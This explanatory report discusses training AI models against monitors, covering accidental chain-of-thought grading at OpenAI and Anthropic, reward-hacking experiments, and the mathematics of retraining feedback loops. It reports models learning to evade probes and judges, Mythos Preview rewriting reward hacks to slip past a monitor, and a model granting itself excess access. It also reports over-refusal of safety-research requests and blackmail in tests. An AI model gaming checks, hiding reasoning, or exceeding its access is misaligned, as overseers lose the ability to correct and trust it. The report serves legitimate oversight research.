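The accident that OpenAI reported in May 2026 seems to have been milder. Some of its graders, the language models that score training attempts, had been able to read the chain of thought. OpenAI discovered this by running a new detection tool over past training. It found no clear harm, and it showed a draft of its report to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. According to the review, the affected grader for GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 1.5 per cent of that model's training attempts.

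OpenAI based its conclusion mainly on two findings. Graders that could read the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that could not, and a measure of how well monitors can read the model's intentions stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for a sister model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and saw no effect on that measure, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

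Redwood Research mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra worry the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. For example, the model's reasoning might mention a power-seeking goal in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader might mark down only those. That would be 15 attempts in every million (the review's figure of 150 has a misplaced decimal point). Over a long training run, the model might stop mentioning the goal while the general measure of readability did not change.

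The comparison of graders was also not very sensitive. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning might disagree 3 per cent of the time because their prompts differ slightly, which would hide an effect of 1 per cent. Leading developers' training runs are so large that even 1 per cent of the affected part could exceed the training in most published experiments on the question. OpenAI responded with its own experiments, all but one of which had more exposed samples than any released model. But those experiments tested other properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounds, which may change at a different speed from rare admissions. The review put the chance that the accident had taught the models to suppress such admissions at about 3 per cent.

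These findings are compatible with Google's. Google's penalty directly targeted the shortcuts revealed in the reasoning, whereas OpenAI's graders had access to the reasoning but it barely affected their scores. In the formula, λ was substantial for Google and close to zero for OpenAI. An operator who discovers an accidental exposure should therefore check how much the exposed text changed the reward, as well as how many examples were affected.

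Anthropic had the widest known exposure to the error. According to its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, the error affected about 8 per cent of that model's reinforcement-learning episodes, all of them involving operating a computer through its screen, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics tasks. Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, went through training with the same fault. Redwood Research applies the 8 per cent figure to all three models, but Anthropic's report gives it only for Mythos Preview. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, Mythos Preview carried out a hidden side task undetected in about 3.8 per cent of attempts with long reasoning, up from roughly zero for earlier models, though its greater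 capability might explain the increase without the error.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier lapses. One was a fault that exposed less than 0.01 per cent of samples near the end of Opus 4.6's training, and the other was an exposure in Claude Opus 4 that apparently came from unclear priorities. Redwood guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

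As a remedy, it proposes that somebody read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward program receives, which takes little effort. If 8 per cent of episodes are exposed, the chance of missing every one is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about one in 4,000. That chance rises to 22 per cent if 1.5 per cent of episodes are exposed, and to 99 per cent if 0.01 per cent are, so rare exposures need an automatic test. Software can change the reasoning, leave the rest of the record alone and check whether the reward changes. The retailer could run the same test on any signal it has decided to keep out of training. If altering the classifier's score changes the reward, the inventory is missing a path from the score to the reward.

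### Penalties, thresholds and discarded answers

Those companies trained on a monitoring signal by mistake. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) did so deliberately in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, to test whether some ways of applying a monitor are safer than others. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in three environments, each with a loophole. The model could pass programming exercises without solving them, earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, or raise its score for a biography by inventing details. They ran every experiment ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data.

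The experiments used two kinds of monitor: a judge, which is a language model that reads the answer, and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. With a plain penalty from either one, most runs on the programming exercises still ended in reward hacking. A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Random errors have no pattern for a model to learn, and simulated monitors that erred at random in 10 or 30 per cent of cases did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

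Wong and colleagues then used the programming exercises to compare three ways of using the monitor's verdict in training. A proportional penalty grows with the monitor's score, so training rewards every small reduction in the score, whether or not the behaviour has changed. A thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward once the score passes a set level. Screening removes flagged answers from the training data without applying a penalty.

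Fewer runs ended in hacking when the monitor contributed more to the reward. Light penalties, and monitors set to flag very little, failed to stop it. But with probes, a larger contribution also went with more learned evasion, and when a proportional penalty had twice the weight of the reward for correct work, 40 per cent of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. Screening kept the model from learning new ways around the probe, although hacks that the probe had never recognised still got through. Screening brought no benefit with judges. As with Cursor's discarded tool calls, screening can also make being left out of the data better for a model than failing.

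The expected rewards behind these results are simple enough to calculate in advance. In the programming exercises, a program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3.0 for passing the tests, so a successful cheat earned 3.5. Honest attempts succeeded about 35 per cent of the time when cheating emerged, so they earned 1.55 on average. With a penalty of 3.0 and a monitor that is right nine times in ten, Wong and colleagues put the expected reward at 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. The table repeats the calculation for half and double that penalty.

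| Penalty | Honest attempt | Cheating | Cheating pays if the monitor catches fewer than | Gain from a cheat the monitor never catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 2.15 | (it always pays) | 1.35 |
| 3.0 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 75 per cent | 2.70 |
| 6.0 | 0.95 | −1.90 | 43 per cent | 5.40 |

With the penalty at half weight, cheating would increase the model's reward even if the monitor caught every case, so the model would have no need to evade it. Doubling the penalty means the monitor can get a good deal worse before cheating increases the reward, but it also doubles what a model gains by evading the monitor. The table doesn't show how easy it is to find a way to evade the monitor, which is what staff would most like to know.

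Better design helped in the other two environments. Wong and colleagues made the monitors more sensitive, replaced hard problems with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge or screening with a probe. In the medical conversations, the improved judge reduced flattery to the level of a model trained without the loophole, without reducing performance, and the improved probe did nearly as well. In the biographies, the improved judge completely suppressed invented facts, while the plain version had no effect. The probe barely helped there, catching 68 per cent of cases in its own training data but only about 30 per cent of the hacks that emerged.

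Easier problems reduced cheating on the programming exercises even without a monitor. All the unmonitored runs on hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60 per cent of those on easy ones, presumably because a model that can earn the reward honestly has less to gain by cheating. The retailer could similarly let the assistant offer something customers like, such as a repair or a voucher, so that it loses less approval by keeping to the refund policy.

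These results all come from one small model that wrote no chain of thought and was tested in environments whose loopholes the researchers already knew. A deployed system has loopholes that nobody has listed, and a larger model may find more of them.

### The case for keeping monitors out of training

Anthropic does not train directly on the verdicts of its training monitors, alignment audits or monitors of deployed models. It keeps them as a final test, and no fix may be tuned against them. When they reveal a problem, staff build a simple, separate evaluation that reproduces it and use that evaluation to try out fixes. The training data for a fix come from a third source, separate from both.

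A Claude model was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic staff traced the refusals to an imbalance between two sets of training data, which had made the model refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. They corrected the imbalance without training on safety-research requests, so the model's responses to those requests remained a fair test of the repair.

Anthropic also tested how feedback affects a monitor by taking transcripts of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably detected and having Mythos Preview rewrite them to be less detectable. When the model had a single attempt, none of the hacks dropped below the level at which staff would treat the problem as severe. When it had up to fifty attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 per cent did. Anthropic calls the second test unrealistically harsh because it never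 trains against this monitor. The test would be much closer to real conditions for a company that did train against its monitor, because the model would have vastly more attempts, although it would see only a number instead of the monitor's reasoning.

The policy is hard to follow, though. Anthropic needed several months to develop its remedy for models that resorted to blackmail in tests, and it has deliberately left some problems alone, including whistleblowing, because it has not done the work to understand their causes. A retailer has no research department, and its assistant keeps promising refunds while staff look for the root cause.

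A monitor kept out of training can still become less effective over time. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought, and expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in the UK AI Security Institute's report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Redwood Research suspects that such indirect effects matter more than a small accidental exposure. A model trained only on its final answers may carry the habits it learns there into its reasoning, and a new model trained on an older one's text may learn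 to leave out whatever the older one had stopped mentioning.

### The case for training on one monitor and saving another

An operator who knows that a system is breaking a rule, and has a detector for it, needs a good reason to leave the detector out of training. The biography and medical experiments show that a penalty based on a judge can remove the behaviour with little or no harm to the system. Training on the detector makes it less trustworthy as evidence, but this is acceptable if the operator has another way to check whether the behaviour has gone.

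A held-out measure is a measurement of behaviour that is never used to train or tune the system. For the retailer, staff might read randomly chosen conversations and compare each promise with the date of the order. Suppose that, before any training on flags, the readers and the classifier both find 20 real breaches in every 10,000 conversations. After the retraining, the classifier finds 4. If the readers also find 4, the penalty has worked. If they find 18, the classifier now misses 14 of them, and most of the apparent improvement comes from those misses. Staff would have to read many conversations to measure breaches this rare, but no amount of data from the classifier alone could distinguish the two cases.

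A second classifier would be cheaper than human readers but much less useful. In three of the programming runs, training reduced one judge's accuracy by 43 per cent. Wong and colleagues then tried three other judges that had played no part in the training, and their accuracy fell by 30 to 34 per cent. The sample is small and stronger judges might lose less accuracy, but monitors that read the same text in a similar way evidently share blind spots. A good held-out measure uses information from another source, such as the refund ledger, the order database or a telephone call to the customer.

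Staff can also make a held-out measure less reliable without ever including it in a reward. Using it once a month to decide whether to release a finished version tunes the system to it very little. But if staff draft fifty sets of instructions and keep the one that scores best on the measure, they have tuned the system to it. Anthropic warns of the same effect when developers repeatedly adjust training against an evaluation.

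Developers can also penalise a behaviour in a way that gives a model less reason to hide it. After early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed reckless actions, such as the model giving itself more access than it should have, Anthropic added training tasks that rewarded the model only for avoiding such actions, not for completing the job. This removes T from the formula, so a model that breaks the rule unnoticed gets no more reward than one that obeys it. Anthropic did not tune these tasks against its evaluations, so the evaluations remained useful. The retailer could do something similar with practice conversations in which customers ask for late refunds and the reward does not depend on approval.

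### A decision rule

Most operators should start from Anthropic's position and depart from it only for specific signals, with a reason for each. For each signal in the inventory, the person responsible can go through these steps in order.

1. If staff can remove the cause, for instance by correcting a faulty reward or closing a loophole, they should do that and leave the monitor out of training.
2. If the signal depends on the model's written reasoning, keep it out of the reward, and test that it really is out.
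3. If there is no held-out measure that gets its information from a different source, build one first. Until it works, the monitor may block messages or call in a person, but it may not train the model.
4. If there is one, staff may train on the monitor's verdicts. They should work out the expected rewards beforehand and set the penalty just high enough that honest work pays better, with some allowance for the monitor getting worse. If the monitor is a probe, they should try discarding flagged answers before penalising them.
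5. After each retraining, use the held-out measure to estimate what share of real breaches the monitor still catches. If that share is approaching the level at which breaking the rule pays, stop training on the monitor and return to the last model that passed.

Under this rule, the retailer cannot yet train on its classifier's flags, because nobody is reading randomly chosen conversations. If people start reading them and practice conversations fail to solve the problem, the retailer can try a thresholded penalty in one monthly retraining. It should then compare the readers' count with the classifier's before deciding whether to use the penalty in a second retraining.

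## Calculating whether repeated retraining will settle

Suppose the first retraining with a penalty goes well and the retailer repeats it every month. Each new model changes what customers write and what the classifier flags, which changes the data for the next model. The theory of performative prediction can show whether this series of models approaches a fixed point. The calculation is easiest to follow for a model that outputs a single number.

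The retailer also has a small forecasting model. It predicts how many forbidden refund promises reviewers will find next week in conversations about headphones. Staff schedule reviewers according to the forecast, and more reviewers find more promises. Each week's findings then go into the data for the next forecasting model. (Conversations that nobody checks are missing from those data, which is a separate problem.)

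### Models that choose their own data

The founding paper, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), describes the effect of a model on its surroundings with a distribution map, written D(θ). It takes the model's parameters θ and returns the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. Retraining is then a repeated update:

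next θ = the θ′ with the lowest average loss ℓ(z; θ′) on data z drawn from D(current θ)

Retraining selects the model that performs best on data from the current model, as if replacing that model would not change the data.

The basic theory also assumes that people have no memory. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in this theory, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Once the retailer's customers know that the word "faulty" gets a refund, they will keep using it with the next assistant, so the theory is an approximation for them.

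Retraining leaves a performatively stable model unchanged, but that model need not be performatively optimal. The optimal model is the one with the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data its own deployment would produce. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin that carries a mark X, which is +1 or −1. A model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θX, and the prediction influences the coin. With numbers chosen for illustration, let the true probability be 0.5 + 0.1X + 0.2θX. The stable model has θ = 0.125. When X is +1, it predicts heads with 62.5 per cent probability, and the coin lands heads 62.5 per cent of the time. The optimal model has θ = 0.167. When X is +1, it predicts 66.7 per cent, but the true figure is 63.3 per cent. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.2333 against 0.2344) because its more extreme predictions make the coin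 more predictable.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Staff can deploy one model, collect the data it produces, retrain, and see whether they get the same model back. To confirm that a model is optimal, they would have to know how every alternative would perform on the data it would produce if deployed, and most alternatives will never be deployed.

### The condition for convergence

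Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ρ = εβ/γ < 1

Each of the three quantities describes something an operator can at least reason about.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data: how far the distribution moves when the parameters move by one unit. The distance is the earth mover's distance, the average distance by which data points must shift to turn one distribution into the other.
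- β is the smoothness of the loss: how much its slope can change when a data point moves by one unit. A large β means that a small change in the data can pull the model a long way.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss: the least curvature it has anywhere. A large γ means a steep-sided bowl, whose lowest point moves little when something pulls on it.

Retraining two models leaves them at most ρ times as far apart as they were before. The ratio ρ is therefore an upper limit on the magnitude of the loop gain. When ρ is 0.5, seven retrainings are enough to cut the distance from the stable model to a hundredth. When ρ is 0.99, guaranteeing the same reduction takes 459 retrainings, or about 38 years at one a month.

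These figures assume unlimited data. With finite samples, the proof requires ρ to be below one half, and the models reach only a small neighbourhood of the stable one.

Retraining may never settle if any one of the assumptions is dropped. Perdomo and colleagues show this for curvature with the loss βyθ, which is a straight line in θ. The parameter θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ. The loss is lowest at θ = −1 whenever y is positive and at θ = 1 whenever y is negative, so retraining jumps between the two forever, however small ε is.

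### A recursion with numbers

The theorem gives a guarantee for the worst case. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works out exactly what happens when the average outcome depends on the prediction in a straight line:

average outcome = s + b × current prediction

Here s is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model's prediction, and b is the feedback coefficient. The headphones example uses s = 2, because complaints reveal two promises a week regardless of the schedule. It uses b = 1.2, which means that each promise in the forecast brings in enough reviewers to find another 1.2.

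The next model picks the prediction a that minimises the average of (a − y)² + δa². The first term is the usual squared error, and the second is a penalty on large predictions, with a weight δ that staff choose. Setting the slope to zero gives a − (average outcome) + δa = 0, so

next model = (s + b × current model) / (1 + δ)

A fixed point x* must satisfy x* = (s + bx*)/(1 + δ), which gives x* = s/(1 + δ − b). Subtracting one equation from the other shows how the distance from it changes:

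next model − x* = [b/(1 + δ)] × (current model − x*)

The loop gain is b/(1 + δ). Unless the loop starts at the fixed point, it converges if and only if |b| < 1 + δ. The 2020 condition gives the same threshold for this squared loss. The sensitivity is |b|, the smoothness with respect to the data is 2 and the curvature is 2(1 + δ), so ρ = |b|/(1 + δ).

The table starts from a forecast of 1. In the columns with a negative b, staff instead respond to a high forecast by tightening the assistant's instructions, so each forecast promise prevents 1.2 real ones.

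| Retrainings | b = 1.2, δ = 0 | b = 1.2, δ = 1 | b = −1.2, δ = 0 | b = −1.2, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 5.84 | 1.96 | 1.04 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 9.01 | 2.18 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 12.81 | 2.31 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 17.37 | 2.38 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Loop gain | 1.2 | 0.6 | −1.2 | −0.6 |

Without a penalty, the positive loop grows until there are no more promises to find or no more reviewers to find them. With δ = 1, it approaches 2.5. The negative loops oscillate, with wider and wider swings unless the penalty is applied, in which case the loops settle towards 0.625.

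The penalty makes the forecast too low, though. When the model predicts 2.5, reviewers find 2 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 5 promises. At any fixed point of the penalised loop, the outcome is 1 + δ times the prediction, which here is double. Staff who notice this will be tempted to double the forecast before drawing up the schedule. If they do, each unit of the model's output has twice the effect, so b becomes 2.4, the gain returns to 1.2 and the forecasts again grow without limit. Stabilising a loop by shrinking its output therefore requires making sure that nobody downstream scales it back up.

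Hardt proposes leaving the penalised model in use and calculating from it where the loop would have settled without a penalty, which is s/(1 − b). This works well when b is below 1. For b = 1.2, the formula gives −10 promises a week. This is a fixed point of the equation, but the number of promises cannot be negative, and retraining also moves away from this value.

Hardt argues that the ranking survives strong feedback. If kettles have a stable signal of 1 and the same b as headphones, the penalised forecasts settle at 1.25 for kettles and 2.5 for headphones, which are in the right order and proportion. Where only the order matters, developers can replace the penalty by rescaling all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining, which recovers the right proportions for any positive b. If nine tenths of the signal comes from the model's own ranking and one tenth from quality,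 the error (measured by the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the stable signal) shrinks by at least a tenth each round.

This result is useful for search and recommendation, but it depends on feedback being equally strong for every item. Hardt also gives the formula for unequal feedback, where the forecasts can rank items in the wrong order. Suppose a reviewer assigned to kettles finds promises more easily, so that their b is 1.8. With δ = 1, the kettle forecast settles at 1/(2 − 1.8) = 5, twice the headphone forecast, although kettles have half the stable signal.

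### Estimating the feedback from three models

Nobody hands the operator a value for b. In Hardt's recursion, three successive models reveal it. Each change is b/(1 + δ) times the one before, so

b = (1 + δ) × (third − second) / (second − first)

In the first column of the table, this is (5.84 − 3.2)/(3.2 − 1) = 2.64/2.2 = 1.2. In the second, it is 2 × 0.36/0.6 = 1.2. In the swinging column with δ = 0, it is 0.24/(−0.20) = −1.2. Staff can then calculate s as well, without waiting for the loop to settle or fail. For a model with many outputs, they compare the changes in its predictions over a fixed set of cases.

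The formula fails if s or b changes between retrainings. For example, if a faulty batch of headphones raises s from 2 to 2.6 before the second retraining, then with δ = 1 the forecasts are 1, 1.6 and 2.26 instead of 1, 1.6 and 1.96. The formula then gives b = 2.2, which is above the limit of 2, so staff would conclude that the loop is about to diverge when its true gain is still 0.6. Noise also distorts the estimate when the loop is close to its fixed point, because both changes in the forecast are small and their ratio is mostly chance.

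An experiment within a single week would be more reliable. The retailer could add 1 to the forecast for a randomly chosen half of its product categories and draw up the schedule as usual. If reviewers find 1.2 more promises in those categories than in the others, b is 1.2. A faulty batch or a busy season affects both halves alike. The experiment only works if assigning extra reviewers to one category doesn't leave fewer for another.

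The calculation also assumes that each model learns from data its immediate predecessor produced. If the data come from the model before that, the same values of b make the loop settle, but it needs about twice as many retrainings. Delay does more harm in loops like the weekly flag count, where staff keep adjusting the existing instructions.

### When the response has a threshold

Compliance systems seldom respond linearly, because an alarm either goes off or doesn't. Suppose the retailer now forecasts the probability of at least one forbidden promise about headphones in a given week. If the forecast is 0.5 or more, staff put a person in every conversation about headphones and no promise gets through. If it is lower, they do nothing and a promise always gets through.

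This example is adapted from Perdomo and colleagues. A forecast of 0 leads to a week with a breach, so the retrained model predicts 1. Staff then step in, there is no breach, and the next model predicts 0. The forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no single forecast is stable.

Thresholds matter because they undermine an old argument that forecasts can account for their own effects. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with statistics and economic theory alone, since forecasts change the economy. Economists answered in the 1950s that a forecast that accounts for its own effect must exist, provided outcomes depend continuously on forecasts. That guarantee does not apply when outcomes jump at a threshold. Farina and Perdomo cite schools in Wisconsin that gave extra help to pupils whose predicted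 chance of graduating fell below a cut-off, and the pupils' actual chances jumped at that cut-off.

A penalty can stop the alternation, but the loop can then settle into a breach every week. With δ = 1.5, a week with a breach leads to a forecast of 1/2.5 = 0.4. That is below the threshold, so staff do nothing, another breach follows and the next forecast is again 0.4.

Strong feedback is also a problem when the response is smooth. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when ρ is only slightly above 1, even with a squared loss and a linear response. This makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in general games, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. No efficient method for computing such an equilibrium is known.

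That does not contradict the simple formula s/(1 + δ − b), because Anagnostides and colleagues confine a large number of parameters to a box, and the hard part is working out which of them end up at the edge of it. A retailer with one forecast could just try a few values. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn against raising the penalty until ρ falls below 1, since this can remove the meaningful stable points along with the instability.

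### Choosing among old models at random

A team that can't find one stable model may still be able to find a stable mixture. In a mixture, the team keeps several models and picks one at random for each case. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that any no-regret algorithm produces an approximately stable mixture of models. Regret is the total loss of a series of models minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight, and an algorithm is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero on any data. After T rounds, an equal mixture of the T models produced is stable to within the regret divided by T. This holds for any distribution map, including those with thresholds. The proof is short because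 no-regret algorithms already guarantee low regret against an opponent who picks the data after seeing the model, and an environment that reacts to the model is a mild case of such an opponent.

One no-regret algorithm for the alarm is to retrain on all past weeks instead of only the latest. The forecast is then the share of past weeks that had a breach. The first eight forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, and the swings shrink. After a year of weekly retraining, the theorem guarantees that no fixed forecast would have beaten the mixture by more than about 0.1 in squared error on average. In practice, staff step in about every other week.

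The retailer might well prefer a constant forecast of 0.5, which would have staff stepping in every week and would prevent every breach. Its squared error is 0.25, almost the same as the mixture's, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either. Retraining would also replace this forecast, because after a run of weeks without breaches, a forecast of zero fits the data best. Safeguards in other fields have been cut for the same reason, when a budget committee saw that nothing had gone wrong for years.

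Mixtures also have practical drawbacks. The retailer has to keep old models running and record which one handled each case. It may also need a large number of models, each of which has to be deployed for a time. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. Their faster method needs roughly d × log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the permitted error. They prove that no method can do much better when high accuracy is needed. That many deployments is feasible for a forecast with ten parameters but not for a neural network with billions.

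They also prove that when ρ is at most 1, averaging the models in the kind of mixture their method finds gives a stable model, so the operator can run that single model instead of the mixture.

### What carries over to language models

Nearly all of this theory assumes a convex loss, one shaped like a bowl, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. Using mixtures of models does not solve this problem. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a loss of 1 − (z − θ)², which is lower the further the model is from the data. If the data simply copy the model, some other model always has a lower loss, and every mixture falls short of stability by at least 0.25.

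*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) goes further by assuming that the data respond to a model's predictions rather than its weights, which people never see. With this assumption, and because common losses are convex in the predictions, the paper proves that retraining a neural network converges, at least to a small neighbourhood of a stable classifier. Its example is content moderation, where people edit rejected posts and resubmit them.

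In exchange, they need stronger assumptions about the data. One is that different models must produce data with the same support, meaning that anything that can occur under one model can also occur under another. This is plausible for a filter whose users choose among familiar kinds of post, but much less so for an assistant that starts using the phrase "you should see that money again soon", which may never have appeared in its earlier conversations.

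Hardt analyses language models that learn to imitate a mixture of real text and text from the previous model. If a fraction λ of the data comes from the previous model, each round multiplies the model's distance from the real text by λ. Even with 90 per cent generated text, the distance halves about every seven rounds. Keeping all the old generated text makes convergence far slower. If nothing is discarded and a tenth of the text added each round is real, halving the distance in the long run takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

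This means that models trained on their own output need not degenerate, but it applies to imitation, and the retailer weights its training data by approval. In the earlier example, customers approved of flattering answers twice as often as plain ones, so each retraining doubled the odds of flattery. Hardt shows that for models trained on yes-or-no outcomes, the recursion applies to the logarithm of the odds. Each doubling adds 0.69 to that logarithm, so s = 0.69 and b = 1. With b = 1 and no penalty, there is no fixed point, and flattery grows until almost every answer is flattering.

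Adding real text helps less under approval weighting than under imitation. Suppose staff write a tenth of each month's data, and one in a hundred of their answers is flattering. Under imitation, the assistant would end up giving flattering answers 1 per cent of the time. Under approval weighting, it settles at about 80 per cent, or about 7 per cent if staff write half the data. The fresh data stabilise the loop under both imitation and approval weighting, but the level at which it settles depends on how strongly approval favours flattery.

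Nobody can calculate ε, β and γ for a large assistant, but staff can measure a few behaviours on a fixed set of prompts for each new model and calculate the ratio of successive changes. This method assumes that the loop follows Hardt's recursion near its present state, so the ratio can indicate a problem but can't prove whether retraining will settle.

Two mistakes are easy to make with this ratio. The first is to take a falling ratio as a sign that the loop is safe, when the ratio also falls as a behaviour approaches its limit. Between the seventh and ninth retrainings, the flattering share rises from 56 to 72 to 84 per cent, giving a ratio of about 0.75, because the loop is settling at total flattery. The second mistake is to measure only one behaviour. The retailer's weekly flag count could have a gain of 0.5 and look healthy while flattery is doubling. When several behaviours influence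 each other, b becomes a matrix, and the loop settles from every starting point only if the matrix's eigenvalues (the gains along its independent directions) all have magnitudes below 1 + δ.

### Why a stable point can still be harmful

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie within a certain distance of each other when the loss meets certain conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that this distance can be too large to be informative, and that retraining can converge on the worst available model.

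Their example fits the recursion with s = 0 and no penalty. The outcome is z = bθ and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. Retraining gives next θ = b × current θ, so with b = 0.8, θ shrinks steadily to zero, in line with the theorem. But a model's loss on its own data is (0.5 − b)θ², or −0.3θ², which is highest at the stable point, where it is 0. The stable point has the highest loss for any b between 0.5 and 1, which is half of the positive range in which retraining is guaranteed to converge.

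Even careful checks of the model against its own data would not reveal this. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) describes an event whose probability is 0.01 higher than the forecast when the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0.01 lower when it is above 0.5. A model that picks at random between 0.5 and a value just above it is stable, and its forecasts match the observed frequencies almost perfectly. Yet its squared error is about 0.25, as high as any model's. A model that always predicts 0 has a squared error of only 0.01, because that forecast lowers the event's probability to 0.01.

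A model that always predicts 1 also has an error of 0.01, because its forecast makes the event almost certain. If the event is a customer defaulting on a loan, the two models are equally accurate, but this one causes nearly everyone to default. Performative optimality is therefore not a safe target either, unless the loss includes harm as well as error.

Even if the monthly models stop changing, the retailer therefore still needs the held-out count to know whether the refund promises have stopped. Miller and colleagues suggest finding a better model by estimating how the data respond to different models, then choosing the best one under that estimate. This requires someone to deliberately deploy different models. For example, the retailer could put a person in every headphone conversation for a month, whatever the forecast, and compare the cost with the refunds it would otherwise have had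 to honour.

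## Choosing how fast and how strongly to correct

Retraining replaces one model with another, but many automatic corrections adjust an existing setting a little at a time. Late measurements do more damage to these gradual corrections. For example, the retailer's message filter scores each draft from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to a forbidden refund promise and blocks any draft that scores above a threshold. Suppose a program now adjusts that threshold every night based on how many forbidden promises got through.

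The retailer tolerates 20 such promises per 10,000 conversations, because a filter strict enough to stop them all would also block refunds the company owes. The program lowers the threshold when the rate is above 20 and raises it when the rate is below 20.

### The largest safe step

Three numbers determine whether this loop settles.

- k is the size of the correction. The program moves the threshold by 0.4 points for each promise above or below the target.
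- g is the strength of the response. Each point changes the rate by 2 promises.
- d is the delay in updates. If reviewers confirm a day's breaches the same evening, d is 0. If they need one or two extra days, d is 1 or 2.

The error is the rate minus the target, and it follows the rule

next error = current error − kg × (error d updates ago)

Here kg is 0.8. In the table, the rate had been 30 for several days before the program started.

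| Updates made | No delay | One update late | Two updates late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 20 | 17 | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 23 | 9 |
| 6 | 20 | 26 | 20 |
| 7 | 20 | 23 | 33 |
| 8 | 20 | 18 | 42 |
| 9 | 20 | 16 | 41 |

All three versions look equally successful after one night. With a delay of two, the program still receives a rate of 30 on the second and third nights, so it makes the same four-point cut three times. Each swing is then larger than the last, and the rate reaches zero by the twelfth update. With a delay of one, the swings shrink slowly.

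The limit lies where the swings neither grow nor shrink. Suppose the error follows a steady wave, sin(ωt), where t counts updates. Its change from one update to the next is

sin(ω(t + 1)) − sin(ωt) = 2 sin(ω/2) cos(ω(t + ½))

and the rule requires this change to equal −kg sin(ω(t − d)). Since cos x = −sin(x − π/2), the two waves line up when ω(t + ½) − π/2 = ω(t − d), which gives ω = π/(2d + 1). They have the same height when kg = 2 sin(ω/2). Faster waves can also satisfy the rule, but only at a larger kg, so the loop settles when

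0 < kg < 2 sin(π / (2(2d + 1)))

If kg is negative, the program moves the threshold the wrong way and the error grows from the start.

A loop inside the limit may still overshoot before it settles. To avoid any overshoot, kg must be no larger than dᵈ/(d + 1)ᵈ⁺¹ (or 1 when there is no delay), a much stricter limit.

| Delay | kg must be below | Largest kg without overshoot | Length of a full swing at the limit |
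|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 updates |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 6 updates |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 10 updates |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 18 updates |

The weekly flag count that cycled forever between 60 and 20 was exactly at the limit, with kg = 1 and a delay of one.

The program's designer chooses k, but g depends on how many drafts score near the threshold. If the assistant starts wording most of its promises the same way, they may all score about 70. Moving the threshold past 70 then changes the rate far more than usual. If g doubles, kg rises to 1.6, and the loop is stable without a delay but unstable with a delay of one.

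### A correct average over a swinging threshold

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, prove a guarantee for this kind of loop that holds however the data behave. Their method adds a range to the output of any forecasting model. The range should contain the true value a fixed share of the time, such as 90 per cent. Standard conformal inference sets the width of the range from the model's past errors and assumes that old and new data are interchangeable. The adaptive version corrects itself after every forecast:

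next α = current α + γ(target − miss)

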